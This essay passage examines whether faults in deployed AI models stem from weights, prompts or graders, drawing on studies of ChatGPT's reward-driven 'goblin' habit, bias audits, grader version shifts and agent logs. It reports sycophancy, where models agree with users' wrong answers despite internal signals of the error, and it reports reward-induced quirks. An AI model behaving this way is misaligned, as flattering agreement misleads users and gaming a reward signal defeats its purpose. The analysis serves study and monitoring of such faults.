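OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless fault through several models. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the company found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 percent more often. By GPT-5.4, 66.7 percent of the uses of the word were in responses to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. Those responses were only 2.5 percent of the total, so they used the word about 78 times as often per response as the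 rest.

The habit started in training, even though that pattern points to the prompt and mentions did fall when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many goblins in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did because its training started before OpenAI found the cause.

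If a firm's assistant kept mentioning goblins through all these versions while its prompt stayed the same, the firm might have searched that prompt for the cause. OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward signal, so its account of how the habit spread is uncertain. But the firm could still have ruled out its prompt as the only cause by checking whether other firms' assistants had the same habit.

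Switching providers is a stronger test than updating, though independently trained models can share faults too. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five providers whether to invest in a startup and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, gender and university varied. In all 16 runs, between September 2025 and October 2026, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua got more money than founders from less famous universities. Models that replaced older ones showed the same preference, but its size differed.

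Facchini's explanation is that the models learned from similar data, in which investors had favored such founders. The prompt is a rival explanation, because its wording stayed fixed. It described each founder by little more than a name and a university, which may be enough to make almost any model use the university. Adding a sixth provider wouldn't settle the matter. A better test would keep the models and change the prompt, for example by adding each founder's work history. (Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair, only that it is large and persistent enough to track.)

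### Less sycophancy, similar machinery

When a fault disappears after an update, its cause may still be there. Outsiders can look for it if the company publishes the weights, as Meta does with Llama. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which share base weights and differ only in post-training.

The study looked at attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Each of these models has 5,120 of them. Pandey first gave the model trivia questions, each with an answer the user believed, and ranked the heads by how much their output differed between right and wrong answers. He then ranked the heads again using different facts, this time asking the model whether plain statements were true or false. If the two rankings were unrelated, about one head would appear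 in the top 72 of both by chance.

He also measured the average difference in the models' internal activity between when the user's belief was wrong and when it was right, then removed that component while the models were answering.

| | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a user's wrong answer | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads in the top 72 of both rankings | 57 | 51 |
| Effect of the edit on agreement | +10.5 points | +27 points |
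| Agreement after the edit | 49.5% | 30.5% |

Sycophancy fell to less than a tenth of its old level, while the overlap between the rankings hardly changed. Pandey interprets the shared heads as carrying a signal that a statement is wrong. On this account, Llama 3.1 detected the user's error but often agreed anyway, and the new post-training mostly changed how the model used the signal. When Pandey removed the signal, much of the agreement came back.

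The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The counts of 57 and 51 compare two tasks within each version, so they don't show that the same heads were responsible in both versions. Llama 3.3 also remained 19 points less sycophantic than Llama 3.1 after the edit, so the new training must have changed something that the edit didn't undo. And a model that has lost its error signal might agree because it can no longer detect that the user is wrong, not because it is flattering them. Pandey responds that switching off the shared heads in three smaller models left their factual accuracy almost unchanged. But one of the three scored 50 percent both before and after, the score expected from guessing on true-or-false questions.

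A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Pandey trained two small models on 1,000 examples that favored correcting the user. Sycophancy fell from 28 to 2 percent in one and from 52 to 28 percent in the other. A detector trained to detect sycophancy from the models' internal activity still identified false statements about as well as before.

This kind of training rewards a model for its answers, and a model can usually reach the same answer through more than one internal process. The new training may weaken the process that led the model to agree without removing it, and a prompt unlike those in the training could trigger it again. Pandey tested only single trivia questions, so Llama 3.3 might still give in after an hour of pressure. Kaplan's retrained Qwen model likewise looked nearly normal until he switched off its reasoning.

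The insurer could make the same mistake about its own prompt. Suppose the prompt includes an instruction to keep payouts low, and the false denials stop after an update because the new model doesn't follow that instruction. The insurer would probably attribute the denials to the old weights and leave the instruction in place. A later version that followed instructions better could start denying valid claims again.

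### When the grader changed

A firm can also make the opposite error and see a change in the assistant when only the measurement has changed. This can happen when a provider updates the language model the firm uses as a grader. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared the scores that old and new versions of such graders gave the same 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam. The researcher fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out only the striking results.

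| Change of grader | Average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched its essay grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would have seen scores fall sharply, even if students had handed in the same essays. Having each version score 100 essays that humans had already graded, then correcting for its average error, removed almost all of the false decline. Twenty such essays were enough to reliably detect four of the five shifts, but the 19-point shift required about 100.

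Agreement with human graders changed along with severity in four of the five cases. The study had predicted "silent" shifts, in which severity would change but agreement would not. A school that tracked only agreement would often have noticed a change, but not whether the new grader was harsher or more lenient.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, also planned their tests in advance. They had three pairs of open models score the same research proposals. They could fix the weights, whereas the essay graders ran on Amazon's servers, where the serving software may have changed along with the model. A pipeline might use such scores to pick the best 30 percent of proposals, so they counted how many of those picks changed between versions. They also scored the proposals twice with the same version to see how many picks changed through ordinary randomness.

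| Change of grader | Average score | Top picks that changed | Beyond ordinary randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

About 45 points of the 59 percent, the worst-sounding figure, would have appeared without any change of version. Mistral's real problem was that the new version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a specific assessment of each one and could list the defects. Rewording the prompt restored some variation in the scores, and the problem didn't appear on code reviews, so it depended on the combination of model, prompt and task.

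Each of these changes needs a different remedy. Qwen's scores mostly moved in one direction, so a correction can repair the average. Gemma's scores fell for weak proposals and rose for strong ones. No single correction can fix that, so a firm would have to regrade its old answers with the new version. Mistral 3.2 is unusable for this task until someone finds a prompt that works. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls that a firm can run to find out which case applies before it relies on a new grader, though they settled the test's thresholds only after seeing much of their data.

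Changing the grader can also make a problem seem to persist unchanged after an update that reduced it. If the new assistant makes half as many false denials but a stricter grader also counts vague answers as denials, the reported rate may stay the same. The insurer would then search its prompt for a fault that might not exist.

### The same rate, different mistakes

A steady error rate doesn't mean that the same errors persist. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared human grades of how well passages answered search queries with grades from successive versions of several models. With a simple prompt, Llama 3.1 matched the human grade about 15 percentage points more often than Llama 3 did. Even so, on 6.7 percent of the passages, Llama 3 had been right and Llama 3.1 was wrong.

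Yu and colleagues describe that 6.7 percent as a share of Llama 3's correct judgments, but it fits their accuracy scores only if it is a share of all judgments. Going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8 percent, and the difference between the two losses, 15.1 points, matches the upgrade's overall gain in accuracy. Llama 3 was right only about 23 percent of the time, so the upgrade lost more than a quarter of its correct judgments. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0 percent of all judgments from right to wrong, nearly half of those GPT-4o Mini had got right. With a longer prompt that broke each query into a set of questions, the loss was 11.5 percent.

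If the newer version of a model is more accurate, reverting to the older one always loses more correct answers than upgrading did. A deployer that reverts to save money should therefore check the questions the newer version answers correctly, as well as the fault it hopes to avoid.

The insurer can use the same comparison to investigate a persistent fault. Suppose it runs 400 stored conversations through both versions, and each version wrongly denies cover in 48, or 12 percent. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, about six conversations would appear in both, since 12 percent of 48 is 5.8. If 40 appear in both, the errors probably share a cause, such as a line in the prompt or something both versions learned in training. An overlap of 12 or 15 might only mean that some claims are hard. Running each conversation several times would show which errors are stable enough to compare.

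### Inside a working organization

Few published cases describe a provider's change altering how an agent behaved inside a working organization, and even the well-documented ones leave the cause uncertain. At AMD, Laurenzo's logs showed Claude Code reading 6.6 files for each one it edited around the start of February 2026, but only 2.0 by mid-March. Anthropic had changed both the model and its reasoning mode in that period, so AMD could tell that the agent was working differently but not why. At Google Labs, Zhang and colleagues never retuned their planning step after the platform replaced its generator, so they couldn't say how far retuning would have restored its performance.

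The most detailed record comes from micro1, a recruitment firm whose AI agent, Zara, interviews job applicants by video. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) analyzed 2,611 interviews that the firm's reviewers had scored between March and August. Adjusted for differences between reviewers, Zara's average score rose by 0.53 standard deviations. The unadjusted average hardly moved because a second reviewer, who joined in May, scored interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. This made it look as if a set of problems had survived every update.

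The study also checked whether scores changed around April 23, when the company behind Zara's voice model launched a new version that micro1 didn't adopt. They barely moved, whereas they had risen by 0.20 standard deviations around micro1's own update eleven days earlier. That update changed the voice model, the speech software and the prompt together, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of them.

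The largest jump came around June 1, when micro1's records show no change to the live agent. Zhang and Esposito can't tell whether the provider altered the model without changing its name, micro1 changed a setting outside its code, or the applicants were different. If a firm with a dated change log and thousands of scored interviews can't rule out a hidden change by its provider, most deployers have little chance of doing so.

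Their study suggests that faults can also persist because nobody has fixed them yet. Reviewers' findings arrived about every two weeks, but micro1 updated the live agent only three times in five months. Serious failures rose for about six weeks after the April update before they began to fall. A fault that survives for months because it hasn't been fixed could have begun in either the weights or the prompt.

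The better-known episodes involve people chatting with ChatGPT, and they leave out much of what shapes an agent's conduct at work, including targets the deployer sets. OpenAI's incentives affected how it trained GPT-4o, but an insurer can also tell its assistant to cut payouts, or reward the team whose assistant closes the most claims. The chat episodes offer no comparison of the same model under two such targets, so they can't show how much misconduct a target adds or whether an update would remove it.

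Deployments also differ in how much of the model's output people check. Someone chatting with GPT-4o saw every answer and could complain about it. An insurer's staff might read one claim decision in fifty, and the customers who receive the others may not know their policies well enough to object. If reported errors fall after an update, the model may have improved, or staff may have started checking different claims.

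Firms are also responsible for systems they don't control. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year. Of the four models Facchini audited in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth on identical prompts. An employer could therefore be relying on a valid audit of a model that it can no longer use or that now behaves differently.

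Finally, organizations divide work among several agents and people, whereas a chat usually involves one user and one assistant. Suppose an insurer uses one agent to summarize each claim and a second to decide whether the policy covers it. If the first leaves out what caused the damage, the second may deny a valid claim for lack of evidence. These false denials would continue even if the insurer replaced the second agent's model and rewrote its prompt, because the fault lies in the summaries.
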